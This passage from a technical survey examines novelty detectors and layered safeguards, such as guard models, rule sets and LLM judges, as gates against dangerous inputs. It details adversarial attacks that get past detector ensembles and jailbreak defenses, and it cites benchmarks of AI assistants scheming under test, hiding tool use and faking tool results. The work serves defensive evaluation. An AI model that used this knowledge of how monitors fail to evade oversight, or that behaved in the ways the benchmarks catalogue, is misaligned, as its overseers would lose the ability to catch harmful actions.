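where $c$ is a cutoff that 95% of familiar images exceed and $\lambda$ is a constant. Below the cutoff, only the median counts. Above it, an image gets a bonus, which is larger if its score barely changes under noise. The reasoning is that scores tend to be more stable for familiar images than for novel ones.

In the main tests, CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. The attacker altered novel images from other collections to make them look familiar, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. At a 5% false alarm rate, this attack raised the miss rate of GEN, a score based on the classifier's output probabilities, to almost 100%. Adding ROSS lowered the miss rate to 88%. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 4 levels, ROSS lowered it from 99% to 70%.

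More noise improves resistance to some attacks but makes the detector worse at recognizing unaltered novel images. These are the miss rates for ROSS with the GEN score.

| Noise level | No attack | Changes of up to 4 levels | Changes of up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32% | 85% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 71% | 85% |
| 0.1 (used in the main tests) | 46% | 70% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 82% | 84% | 84% |

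Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 as a practical balance. Against these attacks, 0.05 looks better by miss rate alone, but 0.1 gives a higher AUROC.

The main attacks targeted only the base score and ignored the noise, the median and the stability bonus. Stoica and colleagues also report one attack on ROSS itself, using five noisy copies instead of 25 and changes of up to 4 levels. It was less effective than the attack on the base score, with a miss rate about 7% lower. They explain that an attacker can get a precise direction in which to change the image from the base score, but has to rely on rough estimates when averaging over noise.

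That explanation is plausible, but the result isn't strong evidence of robustness. An attacker who knows the whole detector can always use the simpler attack, so if the adaptive attack is weaker, its designers may just not have found a good one. The reported miss rates are best read as a minimum for an attacker with full access. Stoica and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, which couldn't reliably defeat ROSS with changes of up to 8 levels but succeeded with much larger ones. They didn't test an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same image to get new noise.

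### What outside evaluators can measure

Secrecy also hides a gate's weaknesses from outside evaluators who want to help, because they can only submit inputs and observe what happens. When they fail to get a dangerous input past the gate, they can't tell whether the gate is strong or whether they needed more queries or information. The operator can give a few evaluators full access under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else then has to trust their report.

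Saltzer and Schroeder favored open design partly because reviewers can examine a mechanism without weakening it. The operator of a keyed gate can publish the method and let evaluators generate their own keys. The evaluators can then measure how often an attack developed under one key works under another, and how many of the gate's answers an attacker needs to recover a key.

Randomness causes a different problem for evaluators, because standard attacks can fail against a random defense even if it is weak. With a deterministic defense, evaluators can search a grid of small changes to each image, as Lucas and colleagues did. On one deterministic defense, their grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD, the standard step-by-step attack, found only 63%. The defense had made harmful changes harder for PGD to find without removing them. Lucas and colleagues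 recommend that anyone who proposes a random defense also test a deterministic version of it.

Evaluators of a keyed gate should also test it with the key disclosed. For Anagram, that test would have shown that the detector was easier to evade with a leaked mask than with no mask.

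## Ensembles of different novelty detectors

An operator can also run several detectors at once, instead of drawing one at random, and let the system act only if all of them accept the input. If detector $i$ accepts the set $A_i$, the attacker needs a harmful input that lies in all of these sets, so adding a detector cannot give the attacker more options. *ATHENA* (2020), which combines many weak defenses for image classifiers, argues for large and varied collections because two or three defenses rarely work against every kind of attack. Variety also helps when there is no attacker. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that combining several novelty scores makes detection more robust across different types of unfamiliar images.

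The argument against attackers has a hidden premise, which is that few harmful inputs fool all the members at once, or that such inputs are hard to find. A smaller set isn't always harder to search. An attacker who can compute every member's score can look for an input that lowers all of them together. With $\kappa(x)$ again standing for everything it costs to find and use an input, an ensemble of $m$ members improves on its strongest member by

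$$
\min_{x\in H\cap A_1\cap\dots\cap A_m}\kappa(x)\;-\;\max_i\,\min_{x\in H\cap A_i}\kappa(x).
$$

This difference is never negative, but it can be close to zero however many members the operator adds.

### What combining costs in false alarms

Suppose five detectors each independently flag 5% of ordinary inputs, and any one of them can stop an action. Together they flag $1-0.95^5$, or 22.6%, of ordinary inputs. The total is lower if the detectors tend to flag the same inputs. Whatever the overlap, it is between 5% and 25%.

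The operator of five independent detectors has to tighten each one to a false alarm rate of 1.02% to bring the total back to 5%, and each detector then catches fewer dangerous inputs. The alternative is a majority vote, which allows each detector a false alarm rate of 18.9% for the same total. The table compares the rules in an invented example where each score follows a bell curve and the five scores vary independently. One of the example's two dangerous inputs tends to score 2 standard deviations above the ordinary average on all five detectors. The other tends to score 4 standard deviations above it on one detector and scores like an ordinary input on the rest.

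| Rule, at 5% false alarms in total | Catches the input that is mildly novel to all five | Catches the input that is very novel to one | Members the attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 64% | 99% or 5%, depending on the detector | 1 |
| Any of five flags | 90% | 96% | 5 |
| At least three of five flag | 98% | 16% | 3 |

Under the "any" rule, each member catches only 38% of the mildly novel inputs, but the five together catch 90%. The majority vote catches even more of them, but it is a poor choice against an adaptive attacker, who can ignore two of the five members.

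These gains depend on the detectors being independent. Five identical detectors would catch 64% of the mildly novel inputs under either rule, the same as one detector. The operator can measure false alarms without assuming independence, by treating the combined verdict as a single score and setting its threshold on held-out ordinary inputs. This doesn't work for misses, because the attacker chooses which inputs to send.

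### Many copies of one design

*MagNet* (2017) describes a defense that is close to a novelty detector, because its designers trained it only on ordinary images. It treats an image as unfamiliar if its autoencoders reproduce the image badly. If any detector flags the image, the system rejects it. Otherwise another autoencoder, the reformer, processes the image to remove small alterations before classification. On CIFAR-10, the defense used three detectors with false alarm rates of 0.5% to 1% each, and the whole defense lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

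The designers didn't expect this to stop an attacker who knew the autoencoders' parameters. They therefore proposed training a large pool of autoencoders and picking from it at random, perhaps again for every input. They said this relies on an attack on one autoencoder rarely working on another, so that the attacker has to fool the whole pool.

Their experiment tested only the reformer, with the detectors removed. It used eight autoencoders with the same architecture but different random starts, trained with a penalty for resembling one another. Accuracy fell to about zero when the attacker guessed the right autoencoder and stayed above 90% when the attacker guessed wrong. Choosing the autoencoder at random gave about 81% accuracy, roughly what we would expect if the attacker guessed right one time in eight.

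In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for images that got past all of them, using stricter thresholds than the defender's. They then tested those images on a system with 16 autoencoders that the attack had not used. The attack succeeded on 99% of handwritten digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average change to the image had to be 37% larger for digits and 50% larger for CIFAR-10 than the change needed to fool an unprotected classifier, an increase Carlini and Wagner consider slight.

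Attacks on one autoencoder transferred poorly to the next, but the pool still gave little protection because an image that fools 32 autoencoders of one kind usually fools others of that kind. An attacker also doesn't need much more computation to beat a pool. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) hypothesizes that covering eight random choices would add only a trivial amount of computation. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that even an attacker unaware of the defense could get past it by using a different measure of how much the image changed.

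### Different data and different networks

Fitting a second detector on separate data gave no protection in Borji's experiment, but both detectors used features from the same network. Using different networks might matter more, and the best evidence on this comes from detectors of AI-generated images.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) attacked seven detectors of generated images. These detectors learn from labeled examples of both real and generated images, so they are not novelty detectors. But several are built on the same kind of pretrained network, or backbone, as novelty detectors often are. The table shows how much of its AUROC a detector lost when attackers could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Three of the detectors use CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and two are similar convolutional networks, an older type of image network.

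| Attack crafted on | Loss for other CLIP-based detectors | Loss for the two convolutional detectors |
|---|---|---|
| One CLIP-based detector | 77.6–95.4% | 3.6–5.5% |
| One of the two convolutional detectors | 2.2–41.4% | 93.3–99.3% (the other one) |
| All six detectors except the target | 86.5–97.6% | 73.5–87.0% |

A single substitute detector helps an attacker much less if it comes from a different family than the target, but it can still help. Attacks on either convolutional detector reduce the AUROC of one of the CLIP-based detectors by 35% to 41%. Attacks designed against six detectors together transfer to the seventh, even if the attacker doesn't know its family.

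That last result is less general than it looks, because each detector in the table was closely related to one of the six. A detector that works quite differently, by judging tiny patches of the image, lost 54.7%, the least of the seven. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried nine detectors from outside the pool, and their losses ranged from 12.6% to 81.1%. On two commercial services, tested with only 50 pairs of generated images, the average score for "AI-generated" fell from 0.65 to 0.01 on one and from 0.59 to 0.45 on the other. A detector with an unfamiliar design can therefore keep some of its value, but nobody could have predicted how much from the design alone. The AUROC losses probably overstate the danger to a gate, because the attack altered both sets of images, as in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' main test.

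The pattern suggests that novelty detectors sharing a backbone shouldn't count as different. Using a different network isn't always enough either, if it measures the same thing. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studied detectors that, like MagNet's, rely on how well an autoencoder reproduces an image. It used autoencoders from three image generators, and an attack on any one of them remained effective against all three detectors. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) varied the training data and the detection method separately and found detectors of generated images highly vulnerable even to attackers who knew neither. It is still unsettled which differences matter most. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) points out that earlier studies either covered few complete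 systems or grouped the differences too broadly.

### Different measurements

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors of altered images. One examines the image itself, another examines the classifier's inner layers, and the third is a density estimator, similar to a novelty score, from Carlini and Wagner's tests of ten detectors. The combination rejected a CIFAR-10 image if any detector flagged it. An attack on all three at once still succeeded, and the average change to the image rose only from 0.11 to 0.18 (the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1). People couldn't see the change, and it was hardly larger than the one needed to beat the strongest detector alone.

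He and colleagues suspected that attacks on one detector were carrying over to the others, so they crafted images against each detector separately.

| Crafted against | Fools the image detector | Fools the inner-layer detector | Fools the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The top two rows support their explanation, but the bottom row doesn't. Images crafted against the density detector fooled the other two only about a fifth of the time, yet the joint attack fooled all three with little extra effort. A low transfer rate means the attacker has to target both detectors, but it doesn't show that inputs fooling both are rare.

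Detectors designed to complement each other also failed. "Feature squeezing" compares a classifier's predictions for an image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the predictions differ too much. Reducing colors removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. On handwritten digits, the changes needed to beat the combination had an average size of 4.76, up from 3.86 for color reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.60 for the combination and 0.95 for color reduction alone. A combination that includes a defense shouldn't be easier to beat than that defense, so the search for changes that beat color reduction presumably missed some smaller ones.

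*TriScore*, a recent test, combines three novelty scores: energy, how easily the predicted label could change, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. The adaptive attack altered familiar images by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. It counted as a success when the classifier gave a wrong label and the gate, set to a 5% false alarm rate, didn't flag the image.

| Network | Success when the attack ignores the gate | Success when it targets the combined score |
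|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 96% |
| RegNet | 45% | 97% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33% | 87% |
| Swin-T | 16% | 99% |

The scores measured fairly different things. On RegNet, energy and the label-change score had a rank correlation of only 0.30 on ordinary images, where 1 means that they rank the images identically. These differences didn't hinder the joint attack, perhaps because all three scores come from one network and the attacker could work backward through it to lower them together. *TriScore* uses a weighted average, so a low score from one member can offset a high score from another. An "any" rule would prevent that, but the paper doesn't report an attack on one.

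Combining the scores helped little at a 5% false alarm rate, even when the attacker ignored the gate. The combined score caught between 6% and 13% of the attacked images, and the best single score caught more on every network, though sometimes only slightly more. But the best score differed between networks, so an operator who had to choose one in advance could easily have picked the wrong one.

### Differences that force a trade-off

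Differences between detectors make an ensemble harder to attack when the changes that get an input past one detector make another more likely to flag it, or make the input less harmful. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli explored a form of this idea for spam filters around 2010. They trained multiple classifiers on random subsets of the data or the features, so that the combined filter would rely less on a few telltale words. A spammer would then have to change more of the message and might spoil it. They found some evidence that this helped, and Yang and Chen's reweighted forests later followed similar reasoning.

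*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) looks for a trade-off between two vision models, one that finds objects and one that marks which pixels belong to them. An attack on both models made both fail, but their wrong outputs differed on where the objects were and how large, so a consistency check still detected the attack. However, the attack only maximized the sum of the two models' errors and was not designed to keep their outputs consistent. Until someone tests an attack that is, the result resembles the early successes of other detectors against attackers who didn't know about them.

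Combining novelty detectors that use different sensors is more promising. If one detector uses a car's camera and another its radar, altering the camera image doesn't change the radar score, so the attacker has to tamper with the scene in a way that both detectors score as ordinary. This should make attacks harder than adding another score for the same image would, although the experiments described here don't test it.

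To test an ensemble, an evaluator can first fix its total false alarm rate and measure the least effort needed to beat each member alone. The evaluator then attacks all the members together, with full access and at least as much effort, and compares the effort needed with that for the strongest member. The attack should allow changes of any size that leave the input harmful. If the joint attack fails, the result should be interpreted with care, because the attack itself may have been weak. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that attacking two text classifiers together got 6 of 13 harmful prompts past both, but that a flaw may have weakened the attack.

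If the operator plans to keep some members secret, the evaluator should repeat the test with copies it builds itself, as Carlini and Wagner did. It should also craft images with one member and every detector on a similar backbone left out, which the attack on six of the seven image detectors didn't do. If those images still pass the omitted member, keeping it secret adds little. An ensemble that is no harder to beat than its strongest member may still be useful against natural shift, but its extra members don't deter an attacker who can search against all of them.

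## How much a novelty gate adds to other safeguards when nobody adapts

A novelty gate that catches most dangerous inputs can still add almost nothing to a system if the existing safeguards catch the same ones. For an operator who already runs a guard model, the gate's usefulness depends on how it performs on the inputs that the guard model misses. Researchers can measure this on fixed test sets, as long as nobody is designing inputs to get past both safeguards at once.

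### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose that two safeguards miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the dangerous inputs, and let $r$ be the correlation of their misses. It is zero when the misses are independent, positive when the safeguards tend to miss the same inputs, and negative when they tend to miss different ones. The joint miss rate, the share of dangerous inputs that both let through, is

$$
p_{12}=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .
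$$

The first term is the rate at which both layers would miss if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance of the misses, which equals their correlation times the product of their standard deviations.

If two safeguards each miss 10% of inputs, they both miss the same input 1% of the time when the correlation between their misses is $r=0$, about 4.9% at $r=0.43$, and 10% at $r=1$. In the invented example of 10,000 daily inputs, the gate missed 10 of the 100 naturally novel ones. If a guard model also missed 10 of those 100, both safeguards would miss 1 input if their misses were independent, but about 5 at $r=0.43$.

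A less accurate safeguard can therefore be the better addition. Suppose an operator has a guard model that misses 10% of dangerous inputs and can add either a second guard model or a novelty gate. The second guard model also misses 10%, but its misses correlate with the first model's at $r=0.43$, so the two together miss 4.9%. The gate misses 40%, but its misses are independent of the guard model's, so the two together miss 4%.

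Correlations are harder to interpret when the miss rates differ. If $p_1\le p_2$, the correlation can't exceed

$$
r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}} .
$$

If a guard model misses 10% and a gate misses 60%, the correlation between their misses can be at most 0.27. At that value the gate catches nothing that the guard model misses, even though 0.27 looks like a weak correlation.

### Why separately built layers fail together

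The hope that separate safeguards fail independently is older than AI safety. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested it on ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for the same task, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

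The programs then ran on a million further tests. Six never failed, and all 27 passed more than 99% of the tests. But on some tests, eight of them failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the chance of even one such test in the million would have been below one in ten billion.

The likely reason is that some parts of the task were harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts they had found hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Engineers call a shared reason for failure a common cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

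Difficulty alone is enough to make misses coincide, as Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly built safeguard misses the input $x$. Two safeguards built separately both miss it with probability $\theta(x)^2$, and averaging over all dangerous inputs gives

$$
\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).
$$

When some inputs are harder than others for both safeguards, both miss the same input more often than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose 10% of dangerous inputs are hard, and each safeguard misses 70% of the hard inputs and one in 30 of the rest. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 1% of dangerous inputs. In this example both miss 5%, even though their misses are independent within each group.

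Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, use this kind of reasoning for security, including intrusion detection. They argue that a probabilistic approach is valid there too, and that some basic insights from reliability modeling still apply.

A novelty gate might avoid part of this problem. Some inputs are hard for a guard model because its training data contained nothing like them, and a gate is more likely to flag those than familiar ones. The two safeguards' misses could even be negatively correlated on such inputs. But a harmful request in everyday wording is hard for both to catch if the guard model wrongly learned to treat that kind of request as safe.

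Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether AI safety methods share causes of failure. They give the example of ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on ratings by people, ratings by another AI, or the supervision of a weaker AI. All three could fail under five of the seven conditions, including when a model learns early in training to fake good behavior and when a task's results are nearly as hard to check as to produce. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over one that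 fails less often but under the same conditions.

Six of the seven techniques can also fail if the model generalizes dangerously from its safety training to new situations. Handing unfamiliar situations to a mentor could help if the novelty score is high where the model generalizes badly. Dung and Mai didn't assess this. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, leaves out monitoring and includes no measurements.

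### Adding novelty detectors to a guard model

The most direct measurement comes from the MOOD benchmark, which Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of harm that researchers can't easily find a new kind to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out certain known failures, and tested the models on those failures.

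Its seven test sets contain between 583 and 2,203 conversations each. One consists of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Each of the other six covers one behavior by the assistant: pretending that a missing or failed tool worked, hiding that it used a tool, writing insecure code, scheming after noticing that it may be under test, flattering the user to an extreme, and trying to control the user.

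Feng and colleagues added a perplexity detector and a Mahalanobis distance detector to the guard model. They combined the scores in a weighted sum, giving the detectors as much weight as possible without catching fewer familiar unsafe conversations. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall, the share of failures caught, for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

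| Test set | One guard model | Five guard models | Guard model and Mahalanobis | Guard model and both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
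| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 80.4% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 31.3% | 29.5% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Adding both detectors to the guard model raised average recall on the seven test sets from 31% to 39%. Feng and colleagues give higher averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, because they include familiar unsafe conversations, 91% of which the guard model already caught alone. Out of 1,000 unfamiliar failures spread evenly over the seven kinds, the guard model alone would miss 687 and the combination 608, about one-ninth fewer. Taking the highest score from five guard models worked slightly worse than using one, because their outputs were highly correlated.

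The gain is largest for jailbreaks, but the combination still missed almost all of the tool and insecure-code failures. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity detects flattery well because many of its words are unusual. When an assistant lies about a tool, only a few words are unusual, and averaging over the conversation hides them.

Feng and colleagues also report that for Qwen2.5, another family of open models, adding detectors helped more than using a guard model 20 times larger. Averaged over the seven test sets, the 1.5-billion-parameter guard model caught 21.5% of failures alone and 29.9% with both detectors, while the 32-billion-parameter model caught 28.5% alone. The Gemma results are less favorable. The smallest Gemma guard model, with 2 billion parameters, caught 27.4% with both detectors, less than the 31.3% that the 9-billion-parameter model caught without any. On the largest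 Gemma model, the two detectors added only 0.4 percentage points, although Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model.

More varied training data could be an alternative to a gate. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. The variety clearly helped with some kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference for most.

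### The price in false alarms

The 1% false alarm rate applies only to familiar safe conversations. To measure false alarms on unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which the training data lacked. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector, false alarms fell to 7.6% and average recall stayed the same. An operator can therefore correct this kind of false alarm with a few examples, but only after someone has noticed it.

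These false alarms can reduce the gate's advantage over a simpler option, lowering the guard model's threshold. At a 2% false alarm rate, the guard model alone reached 44.1% on Feng and colleagues' own average, close to the 45.7% it reached with both detectors at a 1% rate. If just 1% of a service's safe conversations were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the guard model with both detectors would flag about 2% of all safe conversations. The gate's advantage on the same average would then shrink to less than two percentage points until the operator refitted the detector.

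### Novelty as the main test of safety

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes novelty the main test of whether a text is safe. Its system, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. T3 uses three language models to turn each prompt into lists of numbers, then measures how closely the prompt's neighborhood overlaps with those of safe prompts. A statistical model fitted to safe prompts turns these measurements into a novelty score.

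Ganguly and colleagues report how many safe prompts T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful texts. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the best version of T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts. They compare this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a guard model. T3's lead is smaller but still large over the commercial Perspective API, also in their comparison, which flagged 51.7%.

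The lead may partly reflect how the test works. The harmful texts come from the benchmark, while the safe ones come from T3's own kind of data, mostly instructions to a chatbot. A detector that only learned to tell tweets from instructions would also do well. T3 did much worse on six collections closer to what people might ask a chatbot to do. On five of them, it flagged between 45% and 88% of safe prompts, depending on the collection and the version of T3. It probably did worse because many harmful requests in such collections use ordinary language.

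On a test of safe requests that sound risky, T3's two versions flagged 22% and 25% of them, compared with 15% for LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta. A high novelty score therefore can't replace a judgment about harm. T3 might still be a useful second layer, but comparing it with guard models one at a time doesn't show how many of their misses it would catch.

### Counting equivalent independent layers

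*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards miss the same dangerous actions. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and 560 of them were labeled as ones to block. One of the five safeguards was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were judges, which are general chat models that read the action and decide whether it should go ahead. None of the five was a novelty detector, so the results are only indirect evidence about novelty gates.

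Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers. Let $g=\sqrt{p_1p_2}$ be the geometric mean of the two miss rates. If $n$ independent layers each missed a share $g$, their joint miss rate would be $g^n$. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for $n$ gives

$$
n=\frac{\ln p_{12}}{\ln g}.
$$

Two independent layers give $n=2$, and two layers that miss exactly the same inputs give $n=1$. When the miss rates differ, the minimum $n$ is slightly above 1, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two.

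| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |

For the two judges, $\ln(29/560)=-2.96$ and $\ln g=-2.25$, so $n=1.32$. For the rules and the judge, $\ln(7/560)=-4.38$ and $\ln g=-2.13$, so $n=2.06$, where the minimum is 1.06. The formula for the joint miss rate gives a correlation of 0.43 for the two judges and −0.02 for the rules and the judge. The second judge was more accurate than the rules but added much less to the first judge.

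Pairing judges from different companies didn't help much either. An OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model together were worth 1.26 layers when Yang counted only blocked actions as catches. By the same count, pairs among the four original judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and pairs of the rules and a judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09.

Lowering one safeguard's miss rate may not improve the stack at all. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the improved rules caught no more of the dangerous actions that three judges together missed than the original rules did. In contrast, a crude blocklist that missed 86% of dangerous actions still caught a few that three judges had missed.

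Seven joint misses are too few to prove that the rules and judges are independent, and Yang says only that the test found no correlation between them. Independent layers can also be weak. The rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions in the part of the data about cloud systems and similar subjects, which the original rules don't target. On code snippets from another research team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

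It is also unclear why the judges' misses coincide. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The remainder doesn't prove that the judges share a flaw, because the measure of difficulty is imperfect.

### When "send to a human" counts as a catch

Each of Yang's safeguards could also return "review", which sends the action to a human. One judge returned it for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and the others for 2 to 17. Yang counted these first as catches and then as misses. Yang reports that the choice reversed five conclusions, but some of them only became weaker or stronger.

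| Question | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this judge miss? | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, about average |
| How strongly do its misses correlate with other judges'? | 0.15 to 0.25, the weakest | At least 0.33, like the rest |
| How many cases does it add to the other three judges? | 21 | 13 |
| How often do the rules and a judge significantly beat two judges? | 6 of 12 comparisons | 12 of 12 comparisons |
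| How many layers is it worth together with another judge? | 1.40 to 1.57, more than other pairs of judges | 1.34 to 1.44, with about half the advantage |

All five changes occur because an action sent to a human counts in the judge's favor, even if the human then approves it. The judge also appears to catch different cases from the others, but it left some of those cases undecided. Yang's experiment had no human reviewers, so we can't tell from the data which count is right.

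This problem is more serious for a novelty gate, because deferring is the only way it can stop anything. Suppose that a gate misses 10% of dangerous inputs and the mentor approves 20% of the dangerous ones it receives. The share that gets through is then

$$
0.10+0.90\times0.20=0.28 .
$$

Counting every deferral as a catch would give 10% instead of 28%. If nobody is available to review the deferred inputs, the figure depends on whether the system waits or goes ahead.

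### Where a gate adds most

A gate adds most when its score depends on information that the other safeguards don't use. This doesn't always require a separate network. Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector averaged 38.1% recall using the guard model's own last layer, compared with 32.1% using the original model from which they had trained the guard model. The guard model reduces that layer's output to a single verdict, safe or unsafe, while the Mahalanobis distance also responds to changes in directions that don't affect the verdict. The test sets that differed most in those directions had the largest relative gains.

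An operator can check this before deploying a gate by collecting dangerous inputs that the existing safeguards miss and measuring how many of them the gate catches. The test needs a large initial set of dangerous inputs, because only the misses count. A guard model that misses 10% of 560 dangerous inputs leaves 56 to test the gate on. The operator should also measure the added false alarms on real traffic, including unusual but harmless inputs.

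Such a check measures protection against inputs like those in the collection. Feng and colleagues' results and the T3 results both come from fixed test sets, and Yang states that no adversary adapted to the safeguards. An attacker could send only inputs from the 1.3% that both the rules and the judge missed. Yang therefore warns that a value near two equivalent layers shouldn't be treated as protection against someone who targets those joint misses. Yang also notes that an earlier study of a stack under attack found correlated misses in every pair of layers it could measure.

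## What layers are worth when the attacker targets the whole stack

Stacks that begin with a check for unfamiliar text are still a common recommendation. For example, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks each request's perplexity before the model sees it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked such a stack, first one layer at a time and then as a whole.

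### Three quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three easily confused quantities. *Shared vulnerability* is the extent to which the same harmful requests succeed against each layer when the attacker targets the layers separately, with a new prompt for each. The *joint miss rate*, as before, is measured on prompts that both layers see. The *breach rate* is the share of harmful requests that succeed when the attacker targets the whole stack.

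Suppose an attacker gets 70 of 100 harmful requests past a likelihood filter and the same 70 past a guard model, using different prompts for each. The layers' shared vulnerability is 70%. If each layer blocks every prompt written for the other, their joint miss rate on those prompts is zero. The breach rate could still be anything from zero to 70%, depending on how many of the requests the attacker can get past both layers with a single prompt.

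The formula for the joint miss rate requires results from every layer on the same inputs, so it can't predict the stack's miss rate from separate attacks on each layer. Some layers also rewrite the prompt or add instructions, which changes the input to later layers, so the order of the layers can affect the result.

### Seven layers, attacked separately

Alotaibi and Ahmed mainly tested Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose a weak model because they couldn't measure whether layers fail together if the layers never failed. They repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and year that refuses far more readily. The attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests and ran each search three times, for 300 attempts per layer.

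Two of the seven layers, the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic, are close to novelty gates. The filter blocks a prompt if a stretch of it is too improbable under the target model, and the statistic detects unusual tokens without using a model. Two probes are simple classifiers that use the target's internal activations, one at a middle layer of the network and one at an early layer. A guard model with 8 billion parameters classifies prompts and answers. The refusal-priming prompt adds an instruction that makes the target more likely to refuse, and the perturbation aggregator runs several slightly garbled copies of a prompt and combines the results by vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filter, the statistic and the probes to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

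They used three attacks. The first added the same precomputed gibberish suffix to every request and did not try to avoid the safeguards. The other two took the layer under attack into account. The "fluent" attack searched for prompts that read as normal prose, trying a median of 720 prompts per request. The "rewriting" attack used another language model to rephrase the request and tried a median of only 24.

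The table shows how often each attack got a harmful answer from Vicuna, and how often Vicuna failed to answer harmless prompts on similar subjects.

| Safeguard | Gibberish suffix | Fluent attack | Rewriting attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 32% | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe, middle layer | 29% | 73% | 21% | 26% |
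| Probe, early layer | 32% | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 13% | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 5% | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% | 26% |

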